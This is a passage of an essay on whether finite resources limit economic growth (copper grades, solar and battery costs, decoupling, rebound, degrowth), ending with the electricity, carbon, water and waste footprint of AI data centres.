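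He later argued that matter degrades too, because some copper always wears off as dust that nobody can recover. Critics answered that anyone with enough energy can gather scattered atoms, and that the Earth keeps receiving new energy from the sun. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts, while humanity uses energy at about 20 terawatts. The entropy law therefore rules out an economy that runs forever on the same fuel, and it means perfect recycling would take a lot of energy. It doesn't determine when the economy will reach a limit, or show that today's economy is near one.

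Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to the fear of exhaustion in 1974 with an argument from substitution. Suppose that output Q depends on capital K (machines and buildings) and on the yearly use of natural resources R:

Q = K^0.3 × R^0.05 × other inputs

The small exponent on R reflects how little of its income a rich economy spends on raw materials. If resource use halves, about 12 per cent more capital makes up for the loss. Solow showed that in an economy of this type, with a steady population and no new inventions, people could keep consumption constant forever from a finite stock of resources if the exponent on capital is larger than the one on resources. They would use a little less of the stock each year and invest in machines to compensate.

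The same equation also implies that if R falls to a millionth of its present level, ten times as much capital is enough to keep output where it was. But machines contain metal, and nobody can build ten times as many machines from a millionth of the material. Georgescu-Roegen called this kind of substitution a conjuring trick, and Daly's point about saws and lumber applies to it too. The equation may describe small changes well, since economists can check those against data, but there is no reason to trust it when R is near zero.

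Solow knew that his conclusion depended on whether output per unit of resources has a ceiling. If it does, he wrote, catastrophe is unavoidable, but he judged from the little evidence there was that substitution is fairly easy. He also relied on a more modest kind of substitution, in which an abundant material or energy source replaces a scarce one, as has happened many times. He makes a good case that a society can lose any particular resource without becoming poorer if it has a good enough replacement. Georgescu-Roegen and Daly are right that a society can't do without matter and energy altogether.

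McDonagh defends Simon on different grounds in *A Reply to Herman Daly's criticism of Julian Simon's The Ultimate Resource*, arguing that we can never know we are running out, because we can't know what uses future inventors will find for materials that are worthless today. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicts the year a resource will run out, but a limit can exist without anyone knowing where it is. Simon went further in the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite*. He compared resources to the points on a one-inch line, which nobody can ever finish counting, but the line is still only an inch long.

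### Reserves and poorer ores

Copper reserves are the copper that companies have located, measured and could mine at a profit now. The world has about 980 million tonnes of them, which would last about 43 years at the current mining rate of about 23 million tonnes a year. People sometimes conclude that copper will then run out, but reserves are only part of the world's copper resources, which also include deposits that may become profitable later. Estimates of all copper resources, including deposits that geologists expect but haven't found, range from 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

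A mining company has little reason to pay for drilling today to measure ore that it won't dig until 2090. Simon compared reserves to the food in a pantry, which increases when the household expects guests. Between 1950 and 2000, miners extracted much more tin, copper, iron ore, lead and zinc than the known reserves of 1950, yet reserves were larger in 2000, according to an encyclopedia entry at Econlib. The number of years found by dividing reserves by yearly use therefore depends more on how far ahead companies plan than on how much metal is left.

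Depletion lowers the grade of the ore, which is the share of metal in the rock. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. At that grade, a mine must dig and crush about 200 tonnes of rock to get a tonne of copper, and at half the grade it needs 400. The cost of mining and milling per tonne of copper is roughly proportional to 1/grade. Smelting costs don't depend on grade in this way, because the mill first turns any ore into a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper, so the smelter receives the same material whatever the ore's original grade.

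Technology can offset much of the extra energy needed to mine poorer ores. In Chile, the average copper ore grade fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013. Copper mines used 46 per cent more energy but produced about 30 per cent more copper, so energy use per tonne rose by only about 12 per cent, compared with the third predicted by the rule. Arndt and Philibert (2025) find that miners have moved to poorer ores without large increases in energy use, and that copper resources can support the growth they expect with only a small further drop in grade.

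The decline may stop being gradual at some point. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals occur in two forms. A small part of the copper in the Earth's crust sits in distinct mineral grains, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. Nearly all the rest consists of single atoms inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and he thought little lay in between. To free those atoms, a plant would have to break down the rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, this "mineralogical barrier" probably lies near a grade of 0.1 per cent. Abundant metals such as iron and aluminium have no such barrier. Skinner inferred this division, and few people have had reason to survey ordinary rock closely enough to test it. If he is right, most of the copper in the crust cannot be extracted profitably at any price close to today's.

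### Metal for an economy ten times as large

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder estimated what these costs would mean for a much larger economy. He notes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, in wires, pipes and motors, so an economy with twice as many buildings and machines would need about as much copper again as people have mined in all of history. He then follows the known deposits from richer to poorer to find the grade miners would have reached by then, and applies the 1/grade rule.

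The table gives that grade and, for each material, the capital needed per unit of output compared with today. Binder leaves out better technology, substitutes and seabed mining.

| Size of economy | Copper grade | Copper | Iron | Nickel | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | about 2 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | not possible |
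| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.0 | not possible |

Today's reserves hold enough copper to double the economy. An economy five times as large would need another 3.2 billion tonnes, which is well beyond reserves but within total resources. At ten times today's size, the ore grade is close to Skinner's barrier, where Binder warns that the smooth curve probably breaks down. The figure of 3.3 looks optimistic. By his reasoning, a tenfold economy needs nine times the 800 million tonnes mined so far, or 7.2 billion. That is at least a billion more than the estimated total, so such an economy would have to use less copper for its size than today's does.

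If copper ran short, robot builders would probably turn to aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness but weighs a third as much, so an aluminium cable carrying the same current has 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium, and motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as bulky. Smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the half-tonne needed to replace a tonne of copper cable takes about 7.5. This is the modest kind of substitution that Solow relied on. It also supports Daly's argument, because the substitute is itself a material and producing it takes energy.

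Iron hardly gets more expensive as more of it is mined, because even the poorest ores that people mine are about half as rich as the best. Nickel is harder to supply because very little of it is in rich deposits, although one stretch of the Pacific floor holds about 270 million tonnes in loose lumps, twice the reserves on land. The tightest limits may be on metals that machines use in small amounts, such as dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working in hot electric motors. Producing dysprosium would take seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large, because miners must process large amounts of other rare earths to get it. Motors can run without it, but they perform worse.

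Expensive metal would do little to slow a growing economy, because mining is only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new buildings and machines. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, the highest possible growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.77 a year if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times as much capital. If oil and gas extraction needs ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.41.

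Oil is different from copper because people burn it. They have used about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder attributes roughly 500 billion of the barrels used so far to making the buildings and machines that exist today. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, counting transport and other fuel use. Multiplying it by five would take at least 2,500 billion, which even a large contribution from oil shale would barely cover. These figures assume today's methods, but an economy can switch to electricity or make liquid fuel from coal. There is enough coal for several doublings, so the atmosphere would become the limit before coal did, as Daly said.

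Slow mine openings may limit supply long before any of these totals matter. IIMP's *Critical Minerals, Strategic Materials and Mineral Policy* describes a falling rate of large discoveries and a delay of 15 to 20 years before a discovery produces any metal. The mining executive Robert Friedland estimates that the world needs six very large new mines every year until 2050, a pace that past discoveries make highly unlikely. Copper could therefore be scarce for a decade even with plenty in the ground. Robots might dig faster, but much of the delay comes from permits, finance and disputes over land.

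### Ten thousand years of growth

Well-wishers advised Simon to admit that the planet's capacity sets a limit, so that people would take him more seriously. He refused because, he wrote, if he conceded that there were only seven billion years of energy left, some doomsayer would start calculating backwards and conclude that energy is finite for next year too. He had reason to worry about that, but the doomsayer would be wrong, because a finite supply can still be ample for a very long time.

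How long natural resources last depends on how fast the economy grows. In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson considered the extreme case of a world of about ten billion people whose economy doubles every 15 years. In 10,000 years it doubles about 667 times, which multiplies it by roughly 10^200. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms and most of the mass within a million light-years. Hanson assumed the economy could use the whole galaxy, which is generous because nothing that leaves Earth can travel more than 10,000 light-years in that time.

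10^200 ÷ 10^70 = 10^130

Each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. With ten billion (10^10) people in each economy, that is 10^140 people per atom, all living as well as people do now, or one person living 10^140 times as well. The idea fails even with slower growth. World output has recently grown by closer to 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At that rate, each atom would still have to support about 10^61 of today's economies after 10,000 years. Hanson also considered an economy that doubles only once a century, and found that after a million years each atom would have to support 10^2950 people.

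Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had already objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". He argued that once virtual reality is good enough, everyone could rule a simulated paradise and have whatever they want despite a shortage of atoms. He is partly right, since a song or a better medicine can add a lot of value with hardly any extra material. Hanson accepts part of the argument too. According to a summary at Expected Optimism, he showed in a debate about energy that an economy can keep growing with one input held constant as long as another grows. But Hanson expects growth to end because returns eventually diminish on everything.

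Simulations run on computers, though, and as some of Caplan's readers pointed out, a given amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing. If the number of people or simulated worlds keeps doubling, it soon reaches that ceiling. Caplan's best case is therefore a fixed number of people whose lives keep getting better, and Hanson had a test for it. He imagined someone who lives at subsistence level and whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Offer him a choice between today's average living standard, 20 times subsistence, for certain, and a gamble on a standard 10^140 times subsistence:

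certain option: √20 ≈ 4.5

gamble with chance p: about 1 + p × √(10^140) = 1 + p × 10^70

He should take the gamble even if he wins only when 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. That is only ten times as likely as picking one marked atom at random from the galaxy. Hanson thought no experience could be good enough for a human to accept such odds.

The test depends heavily on the square root. Economists often assume instead that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption the man would want a chance of about 1 in 108, and taking those odds on paradise isn't absurd. This makes Caplan's position easier to defend than Hanson allowed. But each further doubling would still have to improve life as much as the last, forever, even though a mind is made of a limited number of atoms.

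Nobody has proved that this is impossible. In a discussion of Holden Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On*, which popularised Hanson's argument, a reader recalled an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. Even if a region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states, which is a conjecture, that implies only that there is a highest possible value, not how high it is. Very large minds might also get more value from each atom than small ones do. Karnofsky replied on Cold Takes that he had never meant to offer a mathematical proof. He finds it more natural to expect that people who learned how best to arrange matter would get close to the limit quickly than that they would keep improving by 2 per cent a year for thousands of years.

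An economy that doubles every 23 years would, in about 5,300 years, be so large that each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of today's world economy. A machine economy that doubled every year would reach that size in 233 years, by which time its ships could have travelled at most 233 light-years. Binder's limits on Earth are far closer. At 3 per cent growth, the economy will be ten times its present size, and short of copper, in about 76 years. The machine economy would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

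## Is advanced technology needed to afford a greener environment?

Rising prices can relieve a shortage of copper but not a shortage of clean air, so someone has to choose cleaner production and pay for it. People often say that only rich, technically advanced societies can do this. This combines the claim that people with comfortable incomes can afford clean air, water and land while poor people can't with the claim that clean production needs inventions that only advanced economies develop. But wealth and technical knowledge don't always go together. Americans in 1970 had the money for solar power, but nobody knew how to make it cheaply. A farmer in Pakistan today can buy a cheap solar panel that Pakistani industry had no part in developing.

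### The environmental Kuznets curve

In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger asked whether a free-trade agreement with the United States would make Mexico more polluted. They compared air pollution in cities around the world with national income per person. Sulphur dioxide and smoke rose with income up to about $4,000 to $5,000, roughly Mexico's level at the time, and then fell. They concluded that growth would probably clean Mexico's air. Economists named this inverted U the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who had proposed a similar curve for inequality. In *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Grossman and Krueger (1994) added measurements of oxygen, faecal contamination and heavy metals in rivers. Most indicators worsened at first and then began to improve, usually before income reached $8,000 per person, or about $25,000 in today's money.

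Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, gives the equation that economists usually fit to such data:

ln E = α + γ + β₁ ln Y + β₂ (ln Y)² + error

E is pollution per person, or its concentration in the air, and Y is income per person. α allows each country its own starting level, and γ captures changes that affect all countries in a given year. If β₁ is positive and β₂ negative, pollution rises and then falls, with its peak at an income of

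Y* = exp(−β₁ / 2β₂)

The exponential makes the peak hard to estimate precisely. If β₁ is 3.6 and β₂ is −0.20, the turning point is about $8,100, but if β₂ is −0.18, it is about $22,000. Real estimates vary even more. For sulphur emissions, Stern and a colleague found a turning point of $9,000 using data from rich countries alone and over $100,000 using a wider sample. In another test, researchers generated unrelated series of random numbers that drift over time, as incomes and emissions do, and found an inverted U in 40 per cent of cases.

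The curve best fits the problem it first described, dirty city air. Stern found that fine-particle concentrations stop rising with income at about the world average income, though he couldn't estimate the point precisely. This is partly because factories and people spread out from crowded centres as countries develop, so city air can improve while national emissions are still rising. In the United States, though, the combined emissions of six common air pollutants fell by about 78 per cent between 1970 and 2023, while the economy more than quadrupled.

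Carbon dioxide emissions show little sign of peaking as incomes rise. Stern points out that one study claiming conclusive evidence of a peak put the average turning point at an income of $378,000 per person. Household rubbish also keeps increasing with income. A likely explanation is that voters who pay for a filter on the local power station breathe the cleaner air themselves, whereas most of the benefit of cutting carbon goes to people in other countries and later decades.

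Stern offers a better account of emissions. At average income, 1 per cent more income per person brings roughly 0.9 per cent more industrial greenhouse gases or sulphur. Even without growth, these emissions tend to fall by 1 to 1.5 per cent a year as cleaner methods and stricter rules spread. At the upper rate of decline, emissions per person fall by about 0.6 per cent a year if income per person grows by 1 per cent, but rise by about 3.9 per cent if it grows by 6 per cent. Rich countries may therefore look cleaner partly because they grow slowly.

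His estimates showed no such downward drift for carbon dioxide, but the data ended in 2010, before clean power became cheap.

Income makes it easier to pay for clean air, but it doesn't determine when a country gets it. China cut its fine-particle pollution by about 40 per cent in the decade after 2013, while it was still a middle-income country, because its government closed boilers and forced power stations and steelworks to clean up.

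### What happened to the price of clean power

The claim about knowledge rests on how new technologies become cheap. For many manufactured goods, cost falls by a similar percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. Engineers call this a learning curve:

C = C₀ × (X / X₀)^(−b)

C is the cost of a unit when cumulative production is X, and C₀ is the cost when it was X₀. The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is the fraction by which the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a study for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates a rate of about 34 per cent for solar power stations and 25 per cent for onshore wind.

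The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar power in 2010 and 2,392 gigawatts in 2025, which is almost six doublings. At a reduction of 34 per cent per doubling, the cost of building a solar power station should have fallen by 91 per cent, but it fell by 88 per cent. Electricity from new solar plants became 89 per cent cheaper over the same period and now costs $44 per megawatt-hour on average.

The curve isn't a fixed law, though. The estimated rate for solar is 22 per cent in China and 49 per cent in Europe, and while building more lowers prices, low prices also lead people to build more. According to Dardour and colleagues, panel prices fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, to near the cost of production, mostly because China had too many factories. Solar electricity got no cheaper in 2025, because higher financing costs cancelled out the savings on equipment. The researchers expect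 the cost of building solar plants to fall by about another 40 per cent by 2035.

Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the price of batteries matters almost as much. McKerracher, head of clean transport at the research company BloombergNEF, puts the average lithium-ion pack at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025. Packs for storing grid electricity were cheaper, at $70, after falling 45 per cent in one year, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). The company expected a further fall in 2026. Instead, the average rose by 5 per cent to $117, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), though this price is still 92 per cent below that of 2010. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to trade disruption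 and soaring demand for grid storage. It is only the second yearly increase since 2010, so it is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

With enough panels and batteries, a sunny region can now get solar power around the clock, at 95 per cent reliability, for $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) compares this with $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and more than $100 for new gas power worldwide. Solar power this reliable costs more in cloudier places, but in much of the world people no longer have to be rich to choose clean electricity, because it is the cheaper option.

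Rich countries did pay for the early development of solar power. Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. In 2004 German households were paying, through their electricity bills, around 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for solar power, more than ten times what it costs today. Their money funded the early doublings of solar capacity, when panels were still expensive. The factories that then made panels cheap were mostly in China, where output per person in 2010 was under $5,000. An advanced economy was probably necessary to invent the solar cell and subsidise it for decades, but not to mass-produce or use it.

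Cheap clean power also does little to reduce pollution in much of the economy. Cleaner ways of making steel, cement and jet fuel exist, but most still cost more than the dirty ones.

### How fast must impact per dollar fall?

The IPAT identity shows how much cleaner technology has to achieve. If output grows by 2 per cent a year, total impact falls only if T, the impact per unit of output, falls by more than 1.96 per cent a year. More ambitious goals need a faster fall:

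| Goal for total impact | Yearly fall in T, no growth | 2% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady | 0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Halve in 25 years | 2.7% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Cut by 90% in 25 years | 8.8% | 10.6% | 11.5% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's figures imply that T for carbon dioxide fell by about 2.3 per cent a year during the 2010s. This would have slightly reduced emissions if world output had grown by 2 per cent a year, but it grew by about 3.5 per cent, so emissions rose. Tomlinson, Torrance and Ripple (2023), in *Scientists' Warning on Technology*, argue that growth in population and affluence has routinely exceeded improvements in T, but that growth in both has slowed enough since 1970 for improvements in technology to have a chance of exceeding it. They also warn that technology won't be enough without political and cultural change.

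Going from no growth to 2 per cent growth adds about 2 percentage points to the required annual fall in T, whatever the goal. Holding impact steady requires T to fall only enough to offset growth, but if the goal is a 90 per cent cut, T must fall by almost 9 per cent a year even without growth. Much of the disagreement over green growth arises because people have different goals from the table in mind.

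### Evidence on decoupling

Decoupling means that output grows faster than environmental impact. It is relative if impact still rises and absolute if impact falls. In a 2020 review of 835 studies, Helmut Haberl and colleagues found that relative decoupling was common for materials and carbon emissions, but absolute decoupling was rare. The recorded rates were far too slow for the large, rapid cuts that climate targets require.

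A country can appear to decouple growth from emissions by closing its steelworks and importing steel. Researchers check for this with consumption-based emissions, which include the emissions from making a country's imports and exclude those from making its exports. Stern cautions that a rich country importing more emissions than it exports doesn't prove that it moved its dirty industries abroad, since its suppliers may simply burn more coal to make the same goods. The studies he reviews find that such moves did little, if anything, to cut pollution in rich countries.

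Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel applied the stricter measure to 36 high-income countries in 2023. They found that 11 of them, including Britain, Germany and France, had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019. They then projected each country's emissions from its trend and compared them with its fair share of the remaining carbon budget. That budget was the carbon the world could still emit with an even chance of staying within 1.5 degrees of warming, and they divided it equally per person. At the rates achieved, the 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent, and would emit 27 times their fair shares in the process.

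The calculation is a fair test of whether those countries were doing enough for 1.5 degrees, but it doesn't reliably show whether growth was the obstacle. The budget for 1.5 degrees has less than four years of present emissions left, so emissions would have to fall by about 25 per cent every year. T would have to fall by 27 per cent a year with 2 per cent growth, 25 per cent with no growth, and 24 per cent if output shrank by 2 per cent a year. Green growth and degrowth fail such a strict target almost equally, because no economy has come close to any of these rates.

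The number of countries achieving absolute decoupling has also been rising. Klaus Hubacek and colleagues found that consumption-based emissions fell while output grew in 23 of 116 countries between 2015 and 2018. In December 2025 the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think-tank, examined 113 countries over the decade since the Paris climate agreement and found absolute decoupling in countries that produce about 46 per cent of world output. Stern's older results gave little reason to expect this. World emissions from fossil fuels still set another record in 2026, because increases elsewhere more than offset the cuts.

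Economic growth is harder to separate from the use of materials. People now extract more than 100 billion tonnes of sand, ore, fuel and crops a year, over three times as much as in 1970. Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues found in 2015 that a country with 10 per cent more output typically uses 6 per cent more material, counting what goes into its imports. This is only relative decoupling, in which material use rises more slowly than output but still rises. Total weight is a crude guide to harm, because a tonne of gravel does far less damage than a tonne of coal, but the figures do not support the idea that rich economies are using less and less material.

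### Jevons and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a tonne of iron by more than two-thirds, yet between 1830 and 1863 their total coal use rose tenfold. Using less coal per tonne made iron cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that output must have grown at least thirtyfold.

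Economists now call the lost part of an efficiency saving the rebound effect. Suppose a new car needs 20 per cent less fuel per kilometre, and its owner drives 4 per cent farther because driving is cheaper. Fuel use is then 0.80 × 1.04, or about 83 per cent of what it was. The owner saves about 17 per cent instead of 20, a rebound of about 16 per cent. If the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, as it did in Scotland, efficiency increases total use.

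Most measurements of this direct effect for driving and home heating in rich countries fall between 10 and 30 per cent, since people whose homes are warm enough have little reason to turn up the heating. But they may spend the savings on a flight, and cheaper energy also helps industry to grow. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of the effect on whole economies and concluded that it may wipe out more than half of the expected energy savings. Those estimates depend heavily on economic models, so the true figure is uncertain. Efficiency still seems to save energy, but perhaps only half as much as engineers calculate. A machine economy that reinvested everything it saved would keep growing, more like the Scottish ironworks than a household that is already warm enough.

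Jevons was right that using coal more efficiently could increase consumption, but wrong that no other fuel could replace it. He calculated that if British consumption kept growing at 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,607 million in 1961, and concluded that growth would have to stop. British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913, and the country's last coal power station closed in 2024. Oil, gas, nuclear power and wind replaced coal, which more efficient boilers alone could not have done. Replacing a dirty source also makes rebound less harmful. If people use more solar power because it is cheap, they add little carbon, though they still need land and metal. A government can also prevent rebound in emissions by capping the total.

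### Ecomodernism and degrowth

Ecomodernists want people to leave more of nature alone by using technology more intensively. Eighteen writers and researchers, including Linus Blomqvist, a critic of the planetary boundaries, set out the programme in *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015). They want high-yield farms, dense cities and concentrated energy so that people need less land even as they become richer.

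The best evidence for the view that a greener environment needs advanced technology comes from farming. Cereals cover about 730 million hectares. At the yields of 1961, today's harvest would need roughly 1.4 billion hectares more, an area the size of Antarctica. This somewhat overstates the land saved, because with lower yields people would have fed less grain to animals. Energy technologies also differ in how much land they use. A nuclear power station that produces one gigawatt takes up a few square kilometres. Solar panels with the same average output need about 100, and plantations growing wood for fuel would need several thousand. A country that gives up firewood and low-yield farming can let forest return.

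Rebound can undermine this plan too. People eat only so much bread, so a better wheat yield tends to spare land. A soybean grower at the edge of the Amazon can sell almost any amount to the world market, so a better yield may make it profitable to clear more forest. Ecomodernism therefore needs protected forests as well as higher yields. Its central claim would be wrong if rich countries with cheap clean energy and high yields kept increasing their total use of land and materials, counting imports. The evidence on materials so far goes against the claim, though the evidence on carbon has moved in its favour.

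Supporters of degrowth, such as Hickel, want rich countries to plan cuts in their use of energy and materials while sharing income and public services more equally. They would cut private jets, large cars, beef and advertising, and expand healthcare and public transport. Herman Daly had already argued that growth becomes "uneconomic" when the extra damage costs more than the extra goods are worth. Output figures can't show whether this has happened because they don't subtract the damage.

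Degrowth advocates' best evidence is about how little energy a good life requires. In 2020 Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues added up the energy needed to give everyone in 2050 decent housing, food, healthcare, schooling and transport. The total was about 60 per cent less than the world uses now, for a much larger population. But this result assumes that everyone has highly efficient buildings, vehicles and appliances. Degrowth may not require new inventions, but it does require manufacturing the best existing ones in enormous numbers.

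Shrinking the economy achieves little without such changes. In 2020 the pandemic cut world output by about 3 per cent and fossil carbon emissions by about 5 per cent, and caused great suffering. Degrowth's supporters fairly reply that a recession cuts the wrong things. They argue that rich countries must stop growing, which would be wrong if those countries reduced carbon, material use and damage to ecosystems to safe levels while output rose. They also argue that people can live well in a smaller economy. This is untested, because no rich country has deliberately shrunk its economy, but it would be disproved if one did and could not keep up its hospitals, pensions and investment in clean power.

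### Must poor countries repeat the dirty stage?

Poor countries are already at the worst point for some kinds of pollution, although the Kuznets curve seems to imply that they must get dirtier before they get cleaner. Smoke from cooking over wood, dung and charcoal kills around three million people a year, nearly all in poorer countries, and gas or electric stoves remove most of the smoke. Access to clean water and sanitation also improves steadily with income, rather than getting worse first.

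Countries that develop late can copy rules and buy equipment that didn't exist when Britain industrialised. Stern reports that poorer countries often adopt cleaner methods only a short time after rich ones. By the early 1990s, many already sold low-lead petrol. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of its total power station capacity, largely because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid electricity.

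Heavy industry is harder to skip. A country without enough roads, drains and housing needs a lot of steel and cement, and the cheapest ways of making both still emit large amounts of carbon. China used coal to build its cities and still gets about half its electricity from coal, even though it makes most of the world's solar panels.

For electricity, the main obstacle is now the cost of borrowing. Solar power has no fuel to buy, so nearly all the money is due before the plant generates any electricity. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* assumes that finance costs 3.8 per cent a year in Europe and 12 per cent in Africa. For a solar plant with average output, built at the world average cost of $667 per kilowatt and paid off over 25 years, repayments would be about $30 per megawatt-hour at the European rate and $61 at the African one. Borrowing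 at the European rate would therefore save an African developer about as much as halving the construction cost.

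## How much do AI and robots burden the environment today?

The data centres and robots that might one day belong to a machine economy already need power stations, mines and water. They use roughly 1 per cent or less of humanity's energy, but their energy use is growing quickly, and a few places bear much of the burden.

### Electricity

Data centres are buildings full of servers that run AI and most other online services. They used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). A one-gigawatt power station takes about six weeks to produce one terawatt-hour. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres' consumption grew by 17 per cent that year, and by 50 per cent at those built mainly for AI. World electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity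 use surged in 2025*.

Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, which puts data centres' share at about 1.7 per cent. Data centres drew about 55 gigawatts on average, or 0.3 per cent of humanity's total energy use of 20 terawatts. Counting the extra fuel that power stations burn to make the electricity roughly doubles that 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows exactly how much of the data centres' electricity goes to AI, because the same building may run a chatbot, a video service and a company's payroll. Common estimates range from a third to two-fifths.

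The IEA's forecasts have been fairly stable so far, though two years is a short time to judge them. In April 2025 it expected data centres to use 945 TWh by 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later its figure was 950 TWh, and in November 2026 it was 1,000 TWh, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports. The agency is much less sure about later years, with a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, according to The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (2025).

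Other forecasts have been far less accurate. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, according to the energy analyst Amory Lovins, whom McKibben quotes in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* In 2023 data centres used 4.4 per cent of US electricity.

AI's total energy use has so far kept rising even though each task takes less and less energy, the same pattern as in the Scottish ironworks. The IEA finds that the electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But people now also ask AI to make videos and carry out long jobs as an agent, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer.

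### Carbon emissions

The IEA expects emissions from data centres' electricity to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. That implies about 175 million tonnes now, which is less than half a per cent of the world's fossil emissions. In its November outlook, the IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030.

The fuel used to power data centres varies greatly by region. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, the IEA expects that by 2030 gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables nearly 70 per cent in the European Union. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* reports that American developers plan about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants for data centres. That is more than the 120 gigawatts that all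 the world's data centres could draw at full power today. Many of these plants will probably never be built. The IEA checked American projects for gas plants at data-centre sites by satellite and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building.

These figures leave out the emissions from making the chips, steel and cement. Kolasi tries to include them in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, and estimates that AI accounts for as much as 1.1 per cent of world energy use in 2026 and 1.2 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. That is about five times the 0.2 per cent of energy that Our World in Data found by counting electricity alone. Manufacturing belongs in the total, but Kolasi's estimate, which he calls a first approximation, is probably too high. He starts from a figure of 788 TWh that includes cryptocurrency mining and office server rooms, and he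 counts every industrial robot as AI.

Chipmaking is the largest item that the usual figures omit. Kolasi calculates that the world's chip plants used about 120 TWh of electricity in 2025, and cites an estimate of 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for the industry in 2026. Chipmaking may emit about as much as running all the data centres, though many of the chips go into phones, cars and washing machines.

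### Water and electronic waste

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove this heat by evaporating water. Others circulate liquid in a sealed loop and cool it with fans, which saves water on site but uses more electricity. Power stations also evaporate water, so the second method can shift water use to them. Researchers estimated in 2021 that about three-quarters of the water used by American data centres is used at the power stations that supply them.

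On that wider count, US data centres used about 230 billion gallons of water in 2023, or 0.9 cubic kilometres, while the country's golf courses used 530 billion gallons. Kolasi argues that data centres have probably overtaken golf since then, which is plausible. His own figures don't support his suggestion that data centres could rival world agriculture within a decade. If their water footprint doubles roughly every two years, as he says, it would reach about 28 cubic kilometres in ten years, 32 times the 2023 figure, whereas irrigation consumes well over 1,000 cubic kilometres.

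Servers wear out or become outdated within a few years. In 2024 Peng Wang and colleagues estimated that generative AI could produce between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total from 2020 to 2030. People threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, so even the high estimate is a small addition. But recyclers handle less than a quarter of electronic waste properly, and the rest can leak lead and other poisons.

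### Five million industrial robots

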